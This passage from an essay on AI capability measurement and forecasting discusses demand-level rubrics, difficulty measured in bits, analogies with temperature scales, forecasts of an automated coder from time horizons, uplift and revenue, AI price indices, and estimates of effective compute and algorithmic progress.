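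This stability is the method's main advantage over an item response model. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that a question's difficulty in an item response model depends on who took the test, whereas the rubrics set the demand levels in advance. An AI model's measured ability can therefore stay the same when new models arrive.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each language model. Each predictor estimated the model's chance of success on a question from the question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. To test these predictors, they compared them with two that used the question's text: a fine-tuned Llama model and a simpler method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

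The table shows AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
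| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels matched the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and beat it on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate, off by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. But their AUROC for o1, the strongest model in the study, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the mix of questions and a shortage of very hard ones.

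The profiles also begin to explain what causes the differences between models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that write out a chain of reasoning did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The evidence on understanding other minds comes from only about 300 questions.

The study's strongest evidence supports the choice of demands and the order of the levels, but it doesn't show how far apart the levels are. The predictor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees that split cases by thresholds, such as whether the logic level is above 3. If someone relabelled levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the trees could split at 9 instead, and their predictions would hardly change.

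Zhou and colleagues nevertheless designed the levels as ratio scales, so that level 6 would mean twice the demand of level 3. Their rule of thumb links each level to the number of people needed before at least one is very likely to answer correctly:

| Level | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 |

The level is the base-10 logarithm of the number of people, so a model that gains one level a year progresses linearly in levels but exponentially in the number of people. The rule also makes the spacing between levels depend on how ability varies among humans, much as IQ does, so the spacing would shift if people became better educated.

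For the strongest models, the ability estimates also depend on the fitted curve. Some exceed 5, the highest level the rubrics cover. The fit assumes that every model would score zero at level 20 and gives this assumption half the total weight. The team proposes a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which would replace some of this extrapolation with data.

### Difficulty in bits

José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of that study, has since built a test whose unit comes from the theory of computation. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes the test, in which AI models continue sequences. One sequence starts with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and its rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy".

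A sequence's difficulty measures how hard it would be to find a hint that lets a small "reference" model continue it:

difficulty = bits needed to specify the hint + log₂(tokens the reference model uses)

The number of bits is −log₂ of the probability that the reference model assigns to the hint's wording, given the sequence. The test uses the lowest-bit hint that a guided search can find. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching through possible hints, and the easiest sequences need no hint. Because a sequence's difficulty doesn't depend on who solves it, the test can include sequences that no current model can solve.

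Hernández-Orallo gave the test to 12 models, and success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities correlated with the ECI at 0.76, but only ten of the models have an ECI value, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.94.

His check on the scale resembles Regnault's test of thermometers. He measured difficulty with three different reference models and compared the resulting abilities. If bits form a ratio scale, changing the reference model should multiply every ability by the same number. The fitted lines passed close to zero, and the correlations were at least 0.985. The table shows the abilities of two models. Each ability is the midpoint between the difficulties at which the model's fitted success rate is two thirds and one third.

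| Reference model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 160 bits | 87 bits | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 239 bits | 121 bits | 2.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 152 bits | 78 bits | 1.9 |

The ratio barely changes, although the abilities change by more than a third. This is better evidence for a ratio scale than most AI measures have, but it comes from only 32 to 51 sequences per reference model. The hardest sequence with Qwen3-8B was at 190 bits, so GPT-5.6 Sol's ability of 239 bits is an extrapolation.

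Proportional results don't show that bits are the only suitable scale either. If one set of abilities is always 1.5 times another, its squares are always 2.25 times the other's squares, so squared bits would pass the same check. One could also replace bits with the amount of searching they represent. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol has nearly twice Haiku's ability in bits, but the search corresponding to Sol's ability would take more than 10²¹ times as many steps as the one corresponding to Haiku's.

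### How far the comparison with temperature goes

Physicists faced this last problem too. In 1848, six years before the definition that science now uses, Thomson proposed a different absolute scale. He made the degrees equal in the sense that a given amount of heat would do the same amount of work in an ideal engine as it fell through any one of them. In modern terms, that scale is a logarithm of today's:

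| Today's Celsius scale | Thomson's 1848 scale |
|---|---|
| −200 | −422 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 54 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 493 |

Both scales use the same ideal engine, and neither depends on any substance. Thomson's later scale agreed closely with existing air thermometers and gave the laws of gases a simpler form. For example, the pressure of a gas in a sealed container is nearly proportional to its absolute temperature. So even in physics, a sound theory allowed both a scale and its logarithm, and convenience helped settle the choice. Goodman's problem about simplicity also remains, because each scale looks simpler to people who already think in it.

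The best reply is that the more laws a scale simplifies, the stronger the case for it. Absolute temperature simplifies the laws of gases, engines and radiation, which would be a remarkable coincidence if its spacing were arbitrary. No AI scale has a comparable record. Loss follows precise laws in training, but no such laws relate it to useful work, and the general factor shows little more than a trend over time.

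Lewis also objects that thermometers roughly agreed from the start, whereas AI measures differ in the shape of their curves. If GPT-4 is set at 0 and GPT-5 at 100, as on a thermometer, o1 scores 65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale but 20 on METR's horizon in minutes. That 45-degree gap is nearly twice the largest gap between mercury and water thermometers. In the logarithm of minutes, o1 scores 60, so the two measures agree about as well as mercury and alcohol thermometers. The objection is right about the measures as people usually plot them. They mostly agree after a logarithm is taken, but this doesn't show whether to use the original measure or its logarithm.

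AI also has few fixed points like the melting point of ice. An unchanged model can serve as one, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 do in the ECI, but two fixed points don't determine the spacing of the ECI, just as they didn't determine the spacing of temperature scales based on mercury and water thermometers.

The fixed points used to define temperature scales also varied at first. The English instrument maker George Adams marked two boiling points, 8°F apart, on one of his thermometers, one for water beginning to boil and one for water boiling vehemently. De Luc found that water with the air removed could reach 112°C before it boiled. A Royal Society committee eventually recommended using the steam above the water, which gave steadier readings.

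Some early instruments were far worse. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. He assumed that shrinkage was proportional to temperature and extrapolated, which put the melting point of iron at nearly 18,000°F. The modern value is about 2,800°F. According to Chang, his critics' methods were just as poorly established as his own. NYU's slides note that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Poor instruments therefore don't prove that a quantity can't be measured. But Wedgwood's error shows the risk of extending a straight line far beyond the range in which the scale has been tested.

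AI researchers have some advantages over early physicists, because they can copy a model exactly, run it as often as they like and change one part of its training at a time. Hernández-Orallo suggests a future experiment of this kind, comparing a model's ability in bits with the compute used to train it and the compute it uses to answer. Suppose that multiplying training compute by ten added 20 bits regardless of answering compute, and multiplying answering compute by ten added 10 bits regardless of training compute. Squared bits wouldn't show this pattern, because the same increase in compute would add more to models that already had higher ability. The experiment could therefore rule out squared bits, but not a count of search steps, because adding a fixed number of bits multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor.

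## The view that forecasts should use events and economic quantities instead

A forecaster can also predict things that need no capability scale, such as the year an AI system first runs a company without human help or the year AI companies' revenue passes a trillion dollars. People largely agree on what these would mean and care about them directly, while hardly anyone outside the field has a reason to care whether a model reaches 170 on the ECI.

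An event has either happened by a given date or it hasn't, so changing the scale used to measure capability doesn't change the event's date. Money is measured on a ratio scale, with a true zero and a unit that no test designer controls, so revenue of $20 billion is twice revenue of $10 billion.

Lizka, who doubts that most benchmarks have meaningful units, recommends this approach. She would use ordinary benchmarks only as loose rankings or collections of milestones, without extending their trend lines or reading off how far AI has come towards human level. Her alternatives are:

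- Track important milestones one by one instead of adding them up.
- Show how much better a new model is by putting its work next to an older model's.
- Follow data on who uses AI, what they pay for it, how much companies invest in it and what it does to the economy.

She accepts that economic data arrive later and are harder to collect, but thinks they are generally more meaningful. She also suggests splitting a critical capability into many fairly independent skills and noting when AI acquires each. If AI acquired 15 of 20 skills at an even pace over three years, the last five should take about one more year. But the tally is itself a measure that counts every skill equally, and the forecast assumes that the missing skills are no harder than the others.

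Events need careful definitions too, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found when it graded its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* in August 2026. The prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 had apparently failed. The scenario also predicted that the leading AI company would by then be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal insiders, but the group found it unclear how to count the company's own AI agents. The least accurate numerical prediction was about how much the public would think about AI. The survey chosen to track this showed no change, but the group believes public attention has grown and wonders whether it picked the wrong survey.

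### An event forecast that turned into an audit

Costa (2026) set out to forecast the dates of AI milestones, but *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* instead explains why the public record couldn't support the forecast. To date a future milestone, a forecaster needs a measure of progress towards it. Costa wanted to use training compute, and so needed to know how capability had risen with compute in past models.

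He collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. He chose the systems for this purpose, and they are not a complete list. The table shows how many have a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

| Available data | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Horizon only | 19 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both numbers. Which numbers are missing depends on what companies disclose, and none of the sample's closed models from 2026 has a compute estimate. A line fitted to the seven points would therefore be weak evidence about today's best models.

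Costa also checked whether results from successive versions of a test belong on one trend line. For the seven systems with time horizons from both of METR's task suites, each doubling on the old suite corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. This difference would shorten a 165-day doubling time to about 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR reported after the change. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few systems, and the 95% interval for the factor runs from just over 2 to 2.6.

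How gains on MMLU compared with gains on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depended on the scale. Across the six models with scores on both, a gain on MMLU corresponded to an almost equal gain on MMLU-Pro in log-odds, a gain 1.3 times as large in percentage points, and a gain twice as large in the logarithm of the score. MMLU-Pro changes the questions and the number of answer options, so the two tests may not measure the same ability. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in the size of gains between two versions of a test would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both.

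The evidence also comes from few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, and any error in its tasks or methods could affect all 52. Costa built the record partly around METR's horizons, so this share doesn't show that METR dominates AI evaluation as a whole.

Costa wants each dated forecast to state its exact target, the test version, the model's tools and computing budget, the data linking the predictor to the target, and how far the sources depend on one another. He also wants forecasters to decide in advance how they will score the forecast. In his review of 56 other sources, he found 16 useful kinds of measurement, from energy use to field experiments, but no single number that could replace the rest.

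### Three routes to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project has the most developed forecast of this kind. Its target event is the "automated coder", which the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition includes no test score, but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer the date from other evidence.

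In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's model originally based such dates on METR's time horizons. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it) and one based on revenue. Each method links the event to a level of effective compute or ECI, and the model then predicts when AI will reach that level.

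The forecaster has to decide how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR's January suite can measure, and counts a month of work as 167 hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Time if horizons double every 4 months | Time if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
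| One year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three years | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

Cutting the required time horizon from three years to one removes about 1.58 doublings (log₂ 3). At a four-month doubling time, this moves the forecast date for the automated coder about six months earlier, although no AI model has changed. The AI Futures Project considers this choice a huge weakness of the method because it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Its forecasters also disagree with others about how much the trend will speed up as effective compute grows, which can move the date even more.

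**Coding uplift.** The simplest version of this route extrapolates uplift minus one, the part of an engineer's speed that AI adds. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time to another value the group mentions.

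| Estimate changed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32x | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 |

The AI Futures Project prefers this approach because the required uplift is less uncertain than a required horizon. The table supports this, since raising the requirement from 20x to 32x delays the event by only four months. The largest uncertainty is instead in today's uplift, and estimates of it put the event anywhere from one to almost four years away.

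The forecast also depends on whether uplift or uplift minus one is assumed to grow exponentially. The group's evidence includes surveys in which Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25x with one model and 4x with another about seven months later. If uplift itself grows exponentially at that pace, it takes about ten months to go from 4x to 20x. If uplift minus one grows exponentially instead, it takes about five months. Subtracting one is reasonable because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, but two survey results aren't enough to determine which quantity grows exponentially.

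The two surveys are also hard to compare because the first figure is a median for people selected as heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. The later model was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for this lengthens the group's estimate of the doubling time from about two months to three and a half. Kokotajlo estimates five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think progress is slower.

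The third route fits an exponential curve relating ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an automated coder. A LessWrong comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* suggests watching for the moment when AI coding is about to earn more than all software engineers combined. That threshold is easy to understand, but an automated coder could arrive long before or after it is reached.

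Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project expects a slowdown and uses a current growth rate of five to seven times a year. With growth in that range, a tenfold difference in the revenue threshold changes the forecast date by 14 to 17 months. The group gives revenue less weight than uplift because it is less clear how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

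All three routes gave the group similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He says he guessed the parameters before seeing what they implied. The agreement is still weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters for every route and all three routes rely on the same projections of effective compute. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favored its existing views, and one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift estimates.

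### Longer horizons and slower programmers

METR has measured uplift directly, and its results show that uplift can track time horizons only loosely. In an early 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, which is an uplift of about 0.84x.

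The AI Futures Project reports that a later METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Between the two studies, the best horizons rose about fivefold, and the effect of AI on developers' productivity went from a clear loss to a modest gain. Someone watching only the horizon could not have predicted the size of that change or known that it started from a loss.

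Part of the gap probably arises because METR's horizons compare AI with people who are new to a project, whereas the developers in the first trial already knew their code. A task that counts as an hour on the horizon scale might have taken them only a few minutes. Writing instructions for an AI and checking its work could easily use up the time saved.

The trial also casts doubt on surveys. Afterward, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x, the same as in the first Anthropic survey. If the Anthropic employees misjudged their speed by as much, their true uplift was below 1x. Uplift minus one would then have been negative, and repeated doubling would never make it positive.

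The AI Futures Project replies that biased answers don't necessarily distort the trend as long as the bias isn't growing. This is true if people always exaggerate their gain in speed (uplift minus one) by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate their total speed by the same factor, because the error is then a much larger share of a small gain than of a large one. The Anthropic employees also did different work with newer models, so METR's results don't show that these employees made the same mistake.

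### The price of a token and the price of a task

A company's revenue is a matter of record, but it is price times quantity. To learn how much more AI work customers are buying, a forecaster has to know how prices have changed, and that requires deciding what counts as the same product.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares several ways to measure changes in AI prices, using 21,024 list prices from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of each product over time. By that method, AI prices fell by about 9% a year from January 2025. The method misses most of the improvement, because AI companies tend to release a better model at the old price instead of cutting the price of an existing one.

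Zhu therefore also estimated how prices changed for a given level of capability:

log(price) = constant + β · capability + month effect

The month effect measures how prices change when capability stays the same. If β is 0.6, a new model that is one unit more capable but costs the same counts as a 45% price cut. With this adjustment, prices fell by about 52% a year. If a company's revenue doubled in a year, its output would have grown by a factor of 2.2 by the first method and 4.1 by the second.

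The capability number in this formula comes from 64 benchmarks and a statistical model much like the one behind the ECI, so the price index has the same spacing problem. Zhu found that six older benchmarks behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because some models' training data included the questions. Leaving these benchmarks out barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the old and new capability estimates was 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices slowed from 52% a year to about 21%. The result changed because the new estimates put different distances between the models. Multiplying all capabilities by a constant would have had no effect, because β would have adjusted.

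This is the clearest evidence so far that spacing matters in practice. An analyst who checked only that the ranking was stable would have missed an error large enough to change the measured growth of an industry. The evidence doesn't show which spacing is right, because the six benchmarks may have given odd results for reasons other than leaked questions.

Forecasters must also choose the unit of sale. AI companies charge by the token, but customers want finished tasks. If the price per token halves but a new reasoning model uses three times as many tokens, each task costs 50% more. To get a price per task, Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks.

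Over the period Zhu compared, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, while the price per task rose by about 60%. Zhu concludes that tasks stopped getting cheaper, but the data can't yet show whether they are getting cheaper or not. The 95% interval for the price per task runs from a 36% fall to a fourfold rise. He is more confident that the two trends differ, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. These figures came from regressions that each covered seven months. When each regression covered 13 months, the price per task fell faster than the price per token, although that result rested on only five monthly changes.

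Some customers also pay less than the list price. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and providers charge less for repeated inputs and for jobs that can wait. Zhu cites a model that had three different prices on different sales channels in the month it came out. He thinks discounts have grown and that actual prices therefore probably fell faster than list prices.

### Capabilities that money shows late or not at all

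Economic quantities measure what people do with AI, so they can miss what it can do. A company may use a new model internally before selling it. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. In that time the model could speed up Anthropic's own research without earning anything from customers.

The delay can be much longer when customers have to reorganise their work, train staff or satisfy regulators before they can use a new capability. Some capabilities may never show up in sales. An AI system that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if its developer refuses to sell that ability, and a forecaster who waits for the first major attack will learn of the ability too late to help prevent that attack. Tests can give a warning before such an event if their results are a reliable guide to it.

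A developer can also raise revenue without improving its models, by advertising, adding data centres to serve more customers, or charging more. Revenue can stay the same when models do improve, for example if prices halve and customers buy twice as much. Costa makes a related point that field studies of AI at work provide a lot of evidence about its real effects, but those effects are hard to attribute to any one model.

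These weaknesses matter less when the forecast is about the economy. An investor who wants to know an AI company's revenue in 2028 doesn't need to separate the effects of better models from those of better marketing. But a forecaster asking what AI will be able to do has to remove the effects of prices and adoption, which again requires a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project links revenue to ECI instead of extrapolating revenue over time, so that its model can account for a slowdown in data centre construction or for AI that speeds up its own development.

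## Whether effective compute is a single quantity

All three of the AI Futures Project's routes to an automated coder rely on projections of effective compute. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does as well as a fixed reference algorithm would with 10²⁵, its effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP and its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

Effective compute is attractive because it seems to make a capability scale unnecessary. A forecaster only has to find the point at which two performances match, and they still match if someone squares the scores or takes their logarithm. The answer comes in FLOP, which have a true zero. The two main sources of progress also combine by simple multiplication:

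effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

If training compute grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, effective compute grows twelvefold. This calculation assumes that the algorithms improve efficiency by the same factor for small models as for large ones.

### When one multiplier is enough

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and treat the gain as a function of compute. A single multiplier is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. In that case, the curves for the old and new algorithms are parallel when performance is plotted against the logarithm of compute.

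Prediction loss gives a simple case in which they aren't. Reducible loss is the loss minus the floor that no amount of scaling would remove. Suppose that it falls with compute *C* as follows, where *k*, *m*, *a* and *b* are positive constants:

old algorithm: reducible loss = *k* · *C*^(−*a*)

new algorithm: reducible loss = *m* · *C*^(−*b*)

A developer trains a model with the new algorithm and compute *C*. To reach the same loss, the old algorithm needs an amount *C*(old) for which *k* · *C*(old)^(−*a*) = *m* · *C*^(−*b*). Solving for *C*(old) and dividing by *C* gives the gain:

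*C*(old) = (*k*/*m*)^(1/*a*) · *C*^(*b*/*a*)

gain = *C*(old) / *C* = (*k*/*m*)^(1/*a*) · *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the exponent *b*/*a* − 1 is zero and the gain is constant. If *b* is larger than *a*, the gain keeps growing as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything.

The table assumes *b*/*a* = 1.25, a starting gain of 10, and compute that grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable AI models. All the models use the new algorithm, which never changes.

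| Year | Training compute | Gain over the old algorithm | Gain over the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 14.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 28.8 | 1 |

Algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.42 a year (4.1^0.25) when measured against the old algorithm, but they don't improve at all when measured against the new one.

Changing the baseline preserves the order of effective-compute values. In this example it raises effective compute to the power of 1.25 and multiplies it by a constant, so an order of magnitude on the new baseline counts as one and a quarter on the old. Equal steps in the logarithm of effective compute remain equal, so two analysts with different baselines would agree on whether progress in orders of magnitude was accelerating. This holds only because both curves are power laws in the same reducible loss. With other curves, changing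 the baseline could make equal steps unequal.

The date at which models reach a given loss doesn't depend on the baseline either, provided that compute keeps growing at the same rate. But the baseline does affect how much of the progress is credited to compute and how much to algorithms, which matters if compute growth changes. If training compute stopped growing, a forecaster who had measured a 1.42-fold gain per year against the old algorithm might expect effective compute to grow nearly sixfold over the next five years, when it would not grow at all if the algorithm stayed the same.

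### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains of this kind in the history of language models. Before 2017 many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which can use all the earlier tokens directly when processing each token.

The team started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. For example, a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original method, and a newer activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17.

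Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from LSTMs, also overstated the total gain. It predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in its original car because the other parts don't suit it, and the test would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

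Next, they trained many sizes of transformer (up to 29 million parameters) and LSTM (up to 20.5 million) on the same web text. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so *b*/*a* was about 1.39. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A transformer with four later improvements reversed had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by nearly the same factor at every size tested.

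The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later found that size and data should grow about equally. The two rules give similar results near the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using the published formulas, assuming developers had followed each rule while it was current.

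Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their results give these gains:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithm of the total gain. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations together would have produced a gain of about 20-fold.

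The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the measured gains of 7.9 and 29. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger, keeping the lines through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent changes always accounted for most of it. Better LSTM tuning might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs.

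Gundlach and colleagues give another example of how much the baseline matters. In a hypothetical series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model for each token, the efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The estimate of zero progress against the ordinary transformer relies on the assumption that mixture-of-experts gains don't depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which these gains grow with compute. One puts the gain over an ordinary transformer at 7 times with 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 times with 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, progress against the ordinary transformer is positive but slower than against the LSTM.

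### Rival estimates of algorithmic progress

An earlier paper led by Anson Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is more than six times the total that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Spread evenly over eleven years, however, the totals amount to growth of 2.5 and 2.1 times a year. (The 2024 paper's own headline rate is slightly higher, at 2.8.)

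The estimates differ more in their methods than in their rates. Ho's team fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of published language models and assumed that efficiency grew exponentially with time alone. Later models also used more compute, so gains from scale could look like gains from new ideas.

Epoch AI's article, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, acknowledges another problem. The statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms on a given date. If laboratories with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, the model can't easily separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that the growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the paper's estimate.

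More recent estimates use other definitions of equal performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scores far higher on MMLU. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon.

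| Estimate | Gain per year | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 2.8 | Prediction loss |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing compute | 2.1 | Prediction loss |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 | Prediction loss |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5 | GPT-2's prediction loss |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2 to 5 | MMLU score |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | Time horizon |
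| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | General capability |

Whitfill and colleagues' estimate shows how the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the measure used. They found that, with the algorithm held fixed, ten times the training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. Without better algorithms, that would require training compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better algorithms account for the remaining factor of roughly 3.5 a year. The 95% interval for that factor is about 2 to 37.

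The best guess of 10 times a year includes improvements in post-training, the stages that follow learning to predict text, and has an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI's article gives a reason to doubt such a high figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year the later model would be about a million times as efficient, but their architectures don't seem different enough for that.

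Better data could explain some of the difference. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers now train models on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are close to what benchmarks test. He thinks Llama 2, an older Meta model trained mostly on ordinary web pages, would probably beat the newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. On that test, the newer model's compute-equivalent gain would be less than one. Few people care about that skill, but the example shows that the gain depends on the test as well as on the two algorithms being compared.

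*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, describes an experiment on the same question. The experiment covers model changes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and data changes from a 2019 collection of web pages to the much larger and better-filtered collections of 2025. The article says a naive reading of the result is that better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

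Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed, so their experiments could not detect such gains. Scale-dependent algorithms also don't easily explain the most recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and gains from scaling up an existing algorithm require more compute.

### Forecasts if compute growth slows

These disagreements matter most for forecasts in which the growth of compute changes. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected growth to slow by perhaps 2029 because of limits on investment or on chip factories. Whitfill and colleagues worked out what such a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts:

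horizon = *F*(*A* · *C*)

growth rate of *A* = *r* · growth rate of *E*

*C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* · *C* is effective compute. *E* is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The second equation comes from a standard economic model of research in which ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more experiments. The equation holds once growth is steady, and it assumes that compute limits research more than labour does, which rules out runaway improvement from software alone.

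Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, which in this model requires *F* to be a power law. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute then lengthens the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen. If the model also includes human researchers, whose number keeps growing at its past rate, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

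Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. When they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon, or 95% after they corrected for models that had too much or too little data for their size. The gains levelled off slightly at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

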